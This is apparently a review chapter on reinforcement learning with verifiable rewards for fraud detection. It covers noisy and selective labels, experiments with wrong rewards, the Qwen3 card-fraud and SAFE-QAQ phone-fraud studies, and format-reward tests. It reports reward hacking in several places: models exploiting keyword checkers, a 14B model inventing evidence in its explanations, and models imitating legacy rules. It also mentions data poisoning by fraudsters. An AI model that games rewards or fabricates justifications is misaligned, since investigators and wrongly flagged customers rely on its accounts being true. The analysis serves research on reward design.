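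An investigator's decision records what one person concluded from a case file. Investigators mostly see cases that an existing system has flagged, and they may know its score when they decide. A second review of the same files would measure how consistent investigators are, but two people can agree and both be wrong. In other fields, where experts can check the answers, even a widely used expert-labelled dataset can be mostly wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%). BIRD was already known for its errors, so this is not an estimate for fraud investigators.

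Suspicious-activity reports are even weaker evidence. A bank sends one to the authorities when it suspects money laundering or another crime, and it seldom learns what came of the report. Without outcomes, nobody can calculate how often the suspicions were right. A model trained on these reports learns to predict which customers a bank's staff would report.

Loan default is the clearest of these events. Many lenders count a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days overdue, so the label takes months to arrive but is hard to dispute. However, it records an outcome, while the lender wanted to judge a risk. If a borrower with a 5% chance of default loses a job and defaults, the accuracy reward counts the approval as a mistake. Lenders can also prevent a default by renegotiating the loan, in which case the record shows a good borrower.

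Moderators label posts by applying a platform's policy, and the policy changes, so a label that was correct in January can be wrong by June. Moderation labels are also unstable under a fixed policy. Liu and colleagues report that even expert labels at Meta often need several rounds of correction.

Company records can show how long labels take to arrive and how often two sources disagree about the same case, but not how many frauds went unnoticed, because those cases look the same as honest ones in every record.

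### Orders that never receive a label

When a company blocks an order, it never finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed the payment. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and that the old detection system blocks 80 orders, of which 60 are fraudulent. The other 920 orders contain 40 frauds. If a model is trained on those 920 orders, the fraud rate in its training data is 4.3%, while the true rate is 10%.

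Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at eBay used training data with about 2.06 million approved payments that had labels and 3.91 million blocked payments that had none. The paper cites Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) among the earlier work on selective labels. Lenders have the same problem, since they learn whether an applicant repays only if they grant the loan.

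A designer who knew the true fraud rate could correct the rate in the labelled data by resampling. But selection also changes which features go with fraud, and this is harder to correct. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 orders combine a new email address with express delivery, and that 30 of these are fraudulent. The old system blocks 40 of the 50, including 28 of the frauds, using a device signal that the new model does not receive. Only the other ten are labelled, and two of them are fraudulent. An accuracy reward on the labelled orders therefore favours "legitimate" for a combination that is fraudulent 60% of the time.

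Testing on approved orders would not expose the mistake, because the test set has the same gap. The new model would look accurate on this combination, and the company would discover the problem only after switching off the old system.

Credit analysts use reject inference, which means estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved. One approach, which goes back to Heckman (1979), models the approval decision together with the outcome and uses the model of the decision to correct the model of the outcome. Another is self-labelling, where a model trained on approved cases labels the rejected ones and then trains on both. Self-labelling works only if rejected cases behave like approved cases with the same recorded features. In the example they do not, because 70% of the blocked orders with this combination of features are fraudulent, compared with 20% of the approved ones. Qu and colleagues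 instead designed a separate reward for eBay's blocked payments.

A more reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of the orders that the company would have blocked. If it approves a tenth of the 80 such orders, it learns the outcome of eight, of which six are fraudulent on average. Each sampled order represents ten, so the company estimates 60 frauds among the blocked orders. Adding the 40 among the rest gives the true fraud rate of 10%. At the earlier figure of 200 dollars per missed fraud, the six frauds cost 1,200 dollars, and approving the two honest orders saves 40 dollars. The sample must be random, because staff who choose which orders to release will pick the ones that look safest, which makes the labels selective again.

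### How label errors change the rewarded verdict

Errors in the labels that do exist can also change which verdict earns more. Let $q$ be the true share of frauds in a set of orders that the model cannot tell apart. Let $m$ be the share of frauds that the records miss, and $f$ the share of legitimate orders that the records wrongly show as fraud. The share with a fraud label is

$$q' = (1-m)\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

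If 60% of the orders are fraudulent, 30% of frauds go unrecorded and no honest customer disputes a charge, then the share of orders labelled fraudulent is $q' = 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. "Fraudulent" is the right verdict for most of these orders, but it earns the reward only 42% of the time, while "legitimate" earns it 58% of the time. Under standard GRPO, the push towards "fraudulent" is proportional to $2q-1$ with correct labels and to $2q'-1$ with these labels. This factor falls from +0.20 to −0.16, so training moves the model towards the wrong verdict at 80% of the original strength.

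With this rate of missing labels, answering "fraudulent" earns more only if the true fraud share is above 0.5/0.7, or 71%. If a company weights its rewards by cost so as to block orders with more than a 9.1% chance of fraud, training on these labels raises that cut-off to 13%.

Errors that are equally common in both directions do less damage. If a share $e$ of all labels is wrong, regardless of what the true label is, then

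$$2q'-1 = (1-2e)(2q-1)$$

For any $e$ below 50%, this has the same sign as $2q-1$. With 30% of labels wrong, the push falls from +0.20 to +0.08 but still favours the right verdict. Such errors slow learning, and more data can make up for that. More data does not help when the errors are lopsided, because the labels on additional orders have the same bias.

Label errors are most harmful when they depend on something the model can read in the record, because the model then learns the errors too. For example, subscription customers often fail to recognise the name on their statement. Suppose that 3% of subscription orders are fraudulent, that 30% of those frauds go unrecorded, and that 8% of honest subscribers dispute the charge. If disputed charges are labelled as fraud, 9.9% of subscription orders will have a fraud label. A model that blocks orders when the estimated chance of fraud is above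 9.1% will then learn to block subscriptions, although only 3% are fraudulent.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the company wants to predict. A merchant loses money on a successful dispute no matter who made the purchase, so it may be satisfied with a model that predicts chargebacks. Calling the customer a fraudster is still wrong, and an explanation that attributes an honest subscriber's order to a card thief is false even if the verdict earns the reward.

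If the company knows the error rates, it can correct for them. If 30% of frauds are missing from the records and there are no false disputes, a true fraud rate of 50% shows up as 35% in the labels, so the company needs a cut-off of 35% on the observed labels. Sampling fraud-labelled orders 1.86 times as often gives that cut-off. Increasing the reward for those orders would not have this effect, because standard GRPO cancels such weights. The correction also assumes that the records miss the same share of every kind of fraud, but a cardholder is more likely to overlook a $5 charge than a $500 one.

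### Experiments with wrong rewards

Researchers have tested how much error RLVR tolerates by giving models wrong rewards on purpose, mostly in mathematics and programming. They usually describe the errors of the checker with two rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write $\rho_0$ for the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho_1$ for the chance that it rejects a right one. If $R^*$ is the correct reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde{R}$ is the reward that the model receives, then

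$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R^*] = (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\rho_0$ and leaves the factor $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training under such errors and predicts that the model learns more slowly when $J$ is between 0 and 1, learns nothing when $J$ is 0, and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

For fraud labels, a positive $J$ is not enough. A wrong label makes the program accept the wrong verdict and reject the right one, so both error rates equal the chance that the label is wrong. In the example with 30% of frauds unrecorded, $J$ is positive for both groups, at 0.4 for fraudulent orders and 1 for legitimate ones. But the frauds push the model toward a fraud verdict by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the legitimate orders push it away by 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The prediction suits mathematics better, because each problem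 has one right answer and the model can learn to tell problems apart, whereas fraudulent and honest orders can look identical.

The experiments appear to contradict each other. In the table, the losses are in percentage points compared with training on correct rewards.

| Study | Task | Error in the reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Python problems | All scores for a problem reversed, 20% of the time | Under 1 |
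| Plesner and colleagues | Python problems | The same, 30% of the time | 2.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Mathematics | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 3.8 |
| Zhu and Kang | Mathematics | Wrong answer key for every question | 9.0 |
| Zhu and Kang | Database queries | 62% of examples wrong through human error | 5.7–12.1 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Any answer containing "Certainly" accepted | 21.3 |
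| Egashira and colleagues | Arithmetic | Any answer containing "python" accepted | 85.0 |

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found the smallest losses in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. With probability $p$, they reversed the score of every rollout for a problem, much as a wrong fraud label does. This reverses the sign of every advantage for that problem, so the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the correct one. At 20% noise, the model therefore received 60% of the normal signal on average and lost less than one point, although the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40% noise. However, they drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so an error on one pass could be corrected on the next, whereas a wrong chargeback label stays wrong on every pass.

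Zhu and Kang studied errors that persist, using a set of supposedly wrong mathematics answers from earlier research. That research had concluded that models could learn from these answers almost as well as from correct ones, but 16.4% of the answers were in fact right. After Zhu and Kang removed them, a model trained on the rest did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Even 10% wrong answers lowered the score by about 1.5 points.

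The wrong answers in that set were mistakes the model had made before training. It was already inclined to give them, so it earned 149% more reward from them than from correct answers. Investigators' labels could have a similar effect. If investigators and the language model both treat a foreign name as suspicious, the labels will reward the model for a prejudice it already had.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, including the one by Lv and colleagues, and concluded that the type of error explains most of the disagreement. Random errors mostly slow learning. Persistent errors in particular questions gradually lower accuracy, and errors that a model can learn to trigger can stop its progress or destroy its ability. The damage also varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions.

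*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, mostly kept reasoning correctly, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy. When the word was "python", the model wrote code with an invented output instead of working out the sum, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training on correct rewards. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the initial error rate did not reveal the problem. Rejecting some correct answers did much less harm, because the model learned to avoid whatever format the checker rejected.

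Tricks of this kind don't work on a program that checks only the verdict, because the explanation can't affect the reward. Fraud labels are closest to the persistent errors that Zhu and Kang studied, and in one respect they are worse. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model's rollouts can match from wrong labels that they can't. In mathematics, a random wrong number in the answer key will usually match none of the rollouts, so they all get no reward and the group produces no update. When there are only two possible verdicts, a wrong label matches every rollout that gives the wrong verdict, so those rollouts are rewarded.

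Average accuracy can also hide the harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models against program tests that accept some incorrect code. Accuracy on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance, but close to half of the reward given in error went to code with real bugs, concentrated in particular tasks. A fraud team would benefit from measuring results separately for each product and payment method, since false disputes probably cluster in a few of them.

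Corrections for wrong rewards have a mixed record. Cai and colleagues propose two. The backward correction replaces the reward with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R}-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

which equals the correct reward on average. The forward correction multiplies each rollout's update by $\rho_1$ if the checker accepted it and by $\rho_1-1$ if the checker rejected it, so it needs only one of the two rates. Both must replace the usual advantage, because GRPO's standardisation would cancel a correction to the reward.

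In one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. Training without a correction lowered a small model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction instead raised it to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. With a real rule-based checker, estimating the error rate during training and applying the forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points.

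Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction on wrong answer keys and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true error rate. The correction assumes one rate for all questions, but wrong keys affect some questions completely and others not at all. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also uses a single pair of rates, estimated from a small set of examples with trusted labels. A payment company could build such a set by investigating a random sample of orders in depth. However, it would need separate rates for different kinds of order, and it would still miss frauds that no investigation can detect.

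### How models and fraudsters exploit the label

A model can raise its reward by predicting the label's errors as well as the fraud. In the subscription example, it learns which customers dispute charges. It can also learn to imitate the old rules if the company fills in the missing labels by treating every blocked order as fraudulent. In the example with 1,000 orders, filling in the labels this way produces 120 fraud labels, of which 20 are wrong. On the 80 blocked orders, a model that copies the old rules matches every label, while a perfect detector matches only 75% of them. Training would then favour copying the old rules on the orders where the company hoped to improve.

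The written reasons can make this harder to notice. The old system may have blocked an order because of a crude rule about the delivery country. The new model has to give reasons, but an outcome reward does not check them, so the model could learn to write a plausible account of suspicious behaviour for every order to that country. A reviewer would then mistake the old rule for an independent assessment.

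Fraudsters respond to detection in ways that make the labels less accurate. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) describes how they vary the details of their accounts until a combination gets through, and abandon the accounts that fail. The abandoned accounts look fraudulent but never do anything that would justify a fraud label, so they are recorded as legitimate. Some fraudsters may create such accounts deliberately to poison the training data. A model trained on these labels would be rewarded for trusting accounts that resemble the fraudsters' own.

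*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that fraudsters can change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of honest customers. A company that watches only for unusual changes in its orders would miss this until the disputes arrived. At eBay, the existing production model's precision at 80% recall, weighted by dollar value, fell from 61.27% in April 2026 to 19.27% in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to a changing mix of fraud. The figures show how quickly a model's performance can shift, but not how much of the change was a response to detection.

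Delay limits automation even when a company audits its decisions. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a method that lets a system act without human review only while recent audits support its decisions. On Elliptic++, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions, the system could decide 75.3% of cases by itself when audit results arrived immediately, and 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late.

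A company that waits a month for disputes to arrive before training gets more complete labels, but they reflect last month's fraud methods. If it trains on last week's orders instead, many of the newest frauds are still labelled legitimate, and the model earns a reward for approving them.

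## Experiments that reward only the verdict and the format

The formal analysis suggests that accuracy and format rewards can teach a model to tell cases apart but do not encourage truthful explanations. Lin and colleagues tested this on real card orders by using only these two rewards and then checking the explanations for errors.

### How GSPO differs from GRPO

Lin and colleagues trained their models with GSPO, which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced. GRPO and GSPO can both reuse one batch of rollouts for several updates, so after the first update the model differs from the version that wrote the rollouts. To allow for this, they multiply each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and they clip this ratio. GRPO computes a ratio for every token. GSPO computes one for the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

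$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose one token in a 300-token answer becomes twice as likely. GRPO's ratio for that token is 2, above a typical limit of 1.2, so GRPO stops reinforcing it. GSPO's ratio for the answer is only 1.002, which is why GSPO needs a much narrower limit. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a single ratio per answer suits a reward that scores the whole answer.

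Lin and colleagues also chose GSPO to keep answers short. GRPO divides each answer's update by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, and they expected this to encourage long answers. They write that GSPO removes the division. It does disappear from the front of the formula, but the exponent $1/|y|$ brings it back. *HISPO* (2026) works out the gradient for one unclipped answer with advantage $A$:

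$$s\,A\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

On the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1, so the GSPO gradient equals the GRPO gradient. Switching to GSPO therefore doesn't explain why the models' answers later became shorter.

Weighting by the ratio may matter little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with and without GSPO's weighting, keeping the clipping in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Like GRPO, GSPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, whether the sentence is true or invented. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that the shared ratio makes it even harder to credit the part of an answer that earned the reward.

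### What training did to the verdicts

Lin and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,900 orders from June to December 2023. They tested the models on 5,000 orders from the following six months, of which 480 were fraudulent. The last two rows of the table show simple rules, calculated from the mix of fraudulent and legitimate orders in the test set.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
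|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | 37.1% | 33.9% | 10.4% | 0.163 | 63.3% | 762 |
| 4B after | 43.1% | 10.6% | 30.8% | 0.359 | 85.2% | 283 |
| 8B before training | 84.4% | 79.4% | 10.2% | 0.181 | 26.8% | 626 |
| 8B after | 42.5% | 10.0% | 31.2% | 0.360 | 85.5% | 447 |
| 14B before training | 52.9% | 50.4% | 10.1% | 0.169 | 49.9% | 523 |
| 14B after | 46.0% | 12.7% | 27.8% | 0.347 | 83.3% | 371 |
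| Approve every order | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 90.4% | – |
| Flag every order | 100% | 100% | 9.6% | 0.175 | 9.6% | – |

F1 roughly doubled in all three models, but the untrained models had scored about the same as flagging every order, which gives an F1 of 0.175. They flagged honest orders almost as often as fraudulent ones, so their verdicts hardly helped to identify fraud. After training, the 8B model flagged 42.5% of the frauds and 10.0% of the honest orders, and this improvement held up on orders from a later period.

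Eight other general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the untrained ones, with F1 scores from 0.12 to 0.18. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "calibration gap", meaning that general models detect the relevant signals but lack a reliable threshold for a "fraudulent" verdict. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 failed to rank the orders by risk. GPT-4.1 flagged 29.0% of the frauds and 27.6% of the honest orders, and GLM-4.5 flagged honest orders slightly more often than fraudulent ones.

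All three trained models are less accurate than the rule that approves every order. The 8B model catches 204 frauds, misses 276 and raises 451 false alarms, for a total of 727 errors, compared with 480 for the rule. Lin and colleagues say the two kinds of error cost about the same. If that were true, the payment company would do better without the model. The model saves money once a missed fraud costs more than 2.2 times as much as a false alarm, which seems likely for most merchants. At the earlier example costs of 200 dollars for a missed fraud and 20 for a false alarm, it would cut the loss on the test set from 96,000 dollars to about 64,000.

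It is harder to say whether a language model is the right tool, because the comparison includes only language models. Lin and colleagues credit XGBoost and LightGBM, two methods that combine many small decision trees, with "remarkable success" in working fraud systems. Either could have been trained on the same orders in minutes. Without a score from such a model, readers can't tell whether an F1 of 0.36 is good for this dataset or whether the text fields improved the results.

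Lin and colleagues also conclude that "less is more", because the 14B model had the lowest F1 of the three. But the difference is small, and they report only one result per model. With 480 frauds in the test set, each recall figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

### Shorter answers and the compressed prompt

Training shortened the average answer by 63% in the 4B model and by 29% in the other two, although no reward depended on length. Lin and colleagues interpret this as the models dropping filler and keeping the useful signals. But a model could also drop useful signals without losing reward, as long as its verdicts stayed right. Moderation models at Meta shortened their reasoning to the point of collapse. The average length alone can't show whether the models here dropped filler or useful signals.

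The three models also developed different styles. The 14B model lists risks and signs of trust before reaching a conclusion, the 4B model writes a single paragraph, and the 8B model states its conclusion first and then justifies it. All three kept earning the format reward because it depends on the tags, not on the order of the argument inside them.

To test the value of open-ended reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained the same models with a second, "compressed" prompt that listed warning signs and reassuring signs chosen by the company's fraud experts and asked for a brief reason. Answers fell to between 61 and 96 tokens, and F1 reached only 0.18 to 0.19. They think F1 was low because the experts' list stopped the models from discovering new patterns and because short answers left too little room to reason.

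Their experiment can't separate these, because the second prompt changed both the content and the length. It also told the models to be deterministic, which may have reduced the variety of rollouts that training needs. The experts' list may also have been a poor fit for this dataset. Running the open prompt with short answers and the experts' list with long ones would help separate the effects of content and length.

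The 8B model had the highest F1 of the three, even though it tended to give its conclusion before its reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after a conclusion can't have helped to reach it. The model may still have benefited from long explanations during training, but its results also give little support to the claim that accurate verdicts need a chain of written steps.

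### Why the 14B model's explanations got worse

Lin and colleagues then checked whether the explanations agreed with the order records, using a hallucination test from DeepEval, an open testing framework. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, compared each explanation with the record and failed any that contained a factual error or unsupported claim. The 4B and 8B models' explanations passed more than 80% of the time before and after training, but the 14B model's pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points.

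One failed explanation concerned an email address first seen 1,960 days earlier. The model treated this as "highly unusual" and as a sign that the address had never been used before, although a five-year-old address is normally reassuring. In the same explanation, it inferred from the customer's name that she was young, and treated her registered age of 65 to 69 as a conflict.

Lin and colleagues describe the fall as a form of reward hacking. They say the larger model is fluent enough to invent convincing evidence and puts persuasiveness ahead of truth "to maximize the reward". However, the reward did not depend on the reasons, so a convincing invention earned as much as a clumsy one or none at all. The email example also isn't very persuasive, since the sentence contradicts the figure it cites.

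Rewarding correct verdicts can indirectly reinforce invented reasons. The 14B model writes its reasons before its verdict, so they affect the verdict. Suppose it has learned that a certain combination of features often means fraud but cannot put the pattern into words. On orders with those features, writing an invented warning makes the verdict "True" more likely, and "True" is usually right. Training would then reinforce the invention because it led to the right verdict.

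Drift is a simpler explanation. If rollouts with a false detail happen to reach the right verdict slightly more often in one batch, training makes that detail more likely. The next batch may have the opposite effect, but the changes need not cancel out, and no part of the reward favours explanations that match the record. A KL penalty would keep the model close to its starting point, but Lin and colleagues' printed objective doesn't include one. In their discussion, they similarly suggest that intense training on a narrow task may have overwritten general abilities that kept the model factual.

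The rollouts from training could help decide between these explanations. For each order, a researcher could compare the verdicts of rollouts that contain an invented fact with those of rollouts that don't. The rollouts with invented facts would be right more often if the inventions helped, and about equally often if the inventions were due to drift. Drift would also probably make repeated runs end with very different pass rates. Lin and colleagues report neither comparison.

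The claim that larger models become less faithful also rests on a single model, the 14B. There is no trend between the 4B and 8B models, and one bad run at 14B would produce the same pattern.

The size of the fall also depends on how strict the test is. Suppose an explanation makes ten separate claims and passes only if all of them are right. If each claim is right 98% of the time, 82% of explanations pass. If each is right 90% of the time, only 35% pass. A modest increase in errors per claim can therefore cause a 47-point drop, though an investigator would still find a mistake in most explanations.

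Lin and colleagues used a single judge from the same model family and do not report checking it against human reviewers. The judge also had to decide which inferences were unsupported. If the 14B model merely started drawing more inferences from the record, its pass rate would fall even if it cited every field correctly. A program could check the cited amounts, dates and addresses, which would separate false facts from doubtful inferences. Lin and colleagues recommend adding a faithfulness reward, and later experiments have tried several.

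### Phone fraud

*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) applies a similar reward to phone calls. The system listens to a recording and answers three questions: what kind of call it is (such as a food order or a ride booking), whether it is fraudulent, and what type of fraud it involves. Its developers started from a version of Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes sound as input, which had already learned from written examples of reasoning about such calls. They then trained it with GRPO in groups of nine, using the reward

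$$R = 5R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + \gamma R_{\text{depth}}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right tags. The third part pays for longer reasoning. If the reasoning has length $\ell$, then

$$R_{\text{depth}} = R^{\max}\min\left(\frac{\ln(\ell+1)}{\ln(201)},\,1\right)$$

The length reward reaches nearly two-thirds of its maximum at 31 tokens and its full value from 200 tokens onwards. But $\gamma$ is 1 only for models that skipped the written examples. The main model did not skip them, so it received no length reward at this stage.

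The next stage shortened the answers. The developers sampled 16 answers to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and trained the model to imitate it. They then ran reinforcement learning again with the accuracy and format rewards and a penalty for each answer more than 200 tokens long. If $E$ is the number of tokens above 200, the penalty term is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = -5\min\left(\max\left(\frac{\ln(E+10)}{\ln(1000)},\,0.1\right),\,1\right)$$

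The penalty is 2.96 for an answer of 250 tokens and 1.67 for every answer of up to 200 tokens. GRPO removes the shared 1.67 when it subtracts the group's mean. The formula therefore gives a 100-token answer no advantage over a 180-token one, yet the average length fell from 181 to 104 tokens in this stage. The model may have generalised from penalties on its longest answers.

A final stage trained the model on unfinished calls. It had to say whether it was hearing the first half of a call, the second half or the end, and it could leave the other questions undecided until the end. The added reward, which has the same weight as accuracy, is

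$$R_{\text{phase}} = r_b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{phase correct}] - r_p\,\mathbb{1}[\text{undecided at the end}]$$

where $r_b$ and $r_p$ are the sizes of the bonus and the penalty.

The table gives the weighted F1 score after each stage. This is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, weighted by how common that answer is, so it isn't comparable with the fraud-only F1 in the card experiment.

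| Stage | Fraud F1 | Fraud-type F1 | Call-type F1 | Reasoning tokens | Seconds of call heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General audio model | 58.5 | 20.5 | 70.2 | – | 48.3 |
| After written examples | 84.8 | 82.9 | 81.3 | about 402 | 48.3 |
| After accuracy and format rewards | 90.2 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 206 | 48.3 |
| After imitating short answers | 89.6 | 86.4 | 81.6 | 181 | 48.3 |
| After the length penalty | 89.6 | 88.2 | 84.6 | 104 | 48.3 |
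| After the call-phase reward | 88.9 | 77.6 | 91.4 | – | 9.0 |

The accuracy and format rewards raised fraud F1 by 5.4 points and nearly halved the reasoning, again with no reward for brevity. (The figure of 402 tokens comes from working backwards from the efficiency scores in *SAFE-QAQ*.)

When the developers skipped the written examples and used only these two rewards, the model reached a fraud F1 of 85.7 with 31 tokens of reasoning, about a sentence or two. Adding the length reward increased the reasoning to 213 tokens, just past the point where that reward stops growing. Fraud F1 rose by only 1.3 points, and fraud-type F1 fell by one point.

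The developers kept a KL penalty in all of these runs because early tests without one became unstable and collapsed. They did not check the reasoning for false statements, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty also prevents the kind of decline seen in the 14B card model. They had a language model grade the reasoning for logic, usefulness and expression, and the total score rose from 6.4 to 8.1 out of 15 in the first round of reinforcement learning. The model was prompted to give lower marks when the conclusion was wrong, so some of that gain reflects better verdicts.

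The last column appears to measure how much of the call the model heard before answering, although *SAFE-QAQ* presents the fall from 48.3 to 9.0 seconds as faster detection. All the earlier versions are listed at 48.3 seconds, even though some write twice as much as others, and the computation itself takes about one second. Deciding after nine seconds is still valuable, since a warning is most useful before the victim sends any money.

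It's less clear that the call-phase reward caused the early decisions. It gives credit for naming the phase and penalizes indecision only at the end. The accuracy reward seems a more likely cause, because a guess might match the label but "undecided" never will. The same incentive discourages a model from referring an order to a person. Guessing early would also fit the drop in fraud-type F1 from 88.2 to 77.6, since the type of fraud may not be clear at the start of a call.

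### The phone dataset and the claim of 70,000 calls a day

All of these scores come from one dataset, *TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which contains 28,511 pairs of audio and text. Some of the people at China Mobile who built it also worked on the detection system. To get the call scripts, the team transcribed real recordings it had already sorted into fraudulent and normal calls, had a language model imitate those transcripts, and had models act out calls between a fraudster and a victim. A speech synthesiser then produced all the audio, including new versions of the real calls. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and conclusions for each call.

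For the imitations and the acted calls, the label largely records whether the script was meant to be fraudulent. This avoids the missing and false disputes that affect chargebacks, but the model may learn to recognise how the scripts were made. Ma and colleagues strengthened emotions such as urgency and false friendliness in the voices of fraudulent calls, so a model that relies on tone would earn the accuracy reward by detecting a setting in the speech synthesiser. *SAFE-QAQ* says that using the caller's voice gives its model an advantage over systems that use transcripts, but this dataset can't show that the advantage would carry over to real fraudsters.

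The paper also says repeatedly that the system analyses more than 70,000 calls a day and prevents financial losses. The volume is plausible. At the reported speed of 1.10 answers per second, one graphics processor could produce about 95,000 answers a day, so answering three questions per call would take two or three processors. But the paper gives no evidence from the working system, such as the number of alarms, the share that were right, or an estimate of the losses prevented.

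The number of calls is also a poor measure of how useful the alarms are. If 1% of 70,000 calls were fraudulent and the model correctly classified 90% of the fraudulent calls and 90% of the honest ones, it would catch 630 frauds a day and raise 6,930 false alarms. An operator that automatically blocked the flagged calls would interrupt eleven honest calls for every fraudulent one.

### Two tests of the format reward

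Tags are easy to check, but a model can use them correctly without putting any reasoning inside. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) looked at two such problems in multiple-choice medical questions. In one, the model states the answer straight away in the space meant for reasoning. For example, when asked how to treat itchy, watery eyes, it wrote only that the most appropriate treatment was ketotifen eye drops. In the other, the model reasons at length before the opening tag.

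They combined the reward for a correct answer with two penalties:

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula leaves out correct answers in the wrong format, which are the most important case for this problem. To calculate $P_{\text{answer}}$, a program turns the reasoning into a vector and compares it with the vectors of phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for too many words before the opening tag.

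They trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 medical exam questions, then tested them on 200 more and on 200 questions from a broader health set.

| | Exam accuracy | Exam format violations | Health-set accuracy | Health-set format violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, no penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
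| Qwen before training | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, no penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but much of the gain must have come from learning the format. Its initial accuracy was 10%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, so many of its answers were probably unreadable. Llama's results are less encouraging. On the exam questions, violations fell from 22 answers to 12 but were still above the level before training. On the health set, the model with penalties had the lowest accuracy and the most violations of the three.

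The violation rate comes from the same detector that set the penalties, so a model could lower it by revealing the answer in words that aren't on the list. In a separate comparison across several thresholds, the penalties cut violations from 13% to 2%, but nearly all of these violations were words before the opening tag. The detector found early answers in at most 1% of responses with or without the penalties, so the comparison gives almost no evidence about whether the more elaborate penalty works.

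Tarek and Beheshti also asked two language models to grade the answers, and their scores for format and reasoning were almost unrelated. One of them, MedGemma, passed an answer that put its reasoning before the opening tag and recommended ethanol for salicylate poisoning, although the patient in the question had normal salicylate levels. In 150 comparisons, fifteen people without clinical training preferred the Llama model trained with penalties 74 times and the untrained one 25 times. The survey did not include the model trained without penalties, so the preference may come from the rest of the training rather than the penalties.

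The term "reward hacking" is questionable here too, because stating the answer early neither raises nor lowers the reward for a correct answer. The same is true for the 8B fraud model that gives its conclusion first.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to choose the better of two answers, including pairs where the worse answer had a misleadingly appealing feature, such as extra length or a citation. A correct choice earned 1 and a badly formatted response lost 0.5, so a correct choice in the wrong format still earned more than a wrong choice in the right one. To isolate the effect of the format penalty, they repeated the training from the same starting point without it.

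| | With format penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices reversed by a misleading feature | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| RewardBench | 79.7% | 77.9% |
| JudgeBench | 49.7% | 42.9% |
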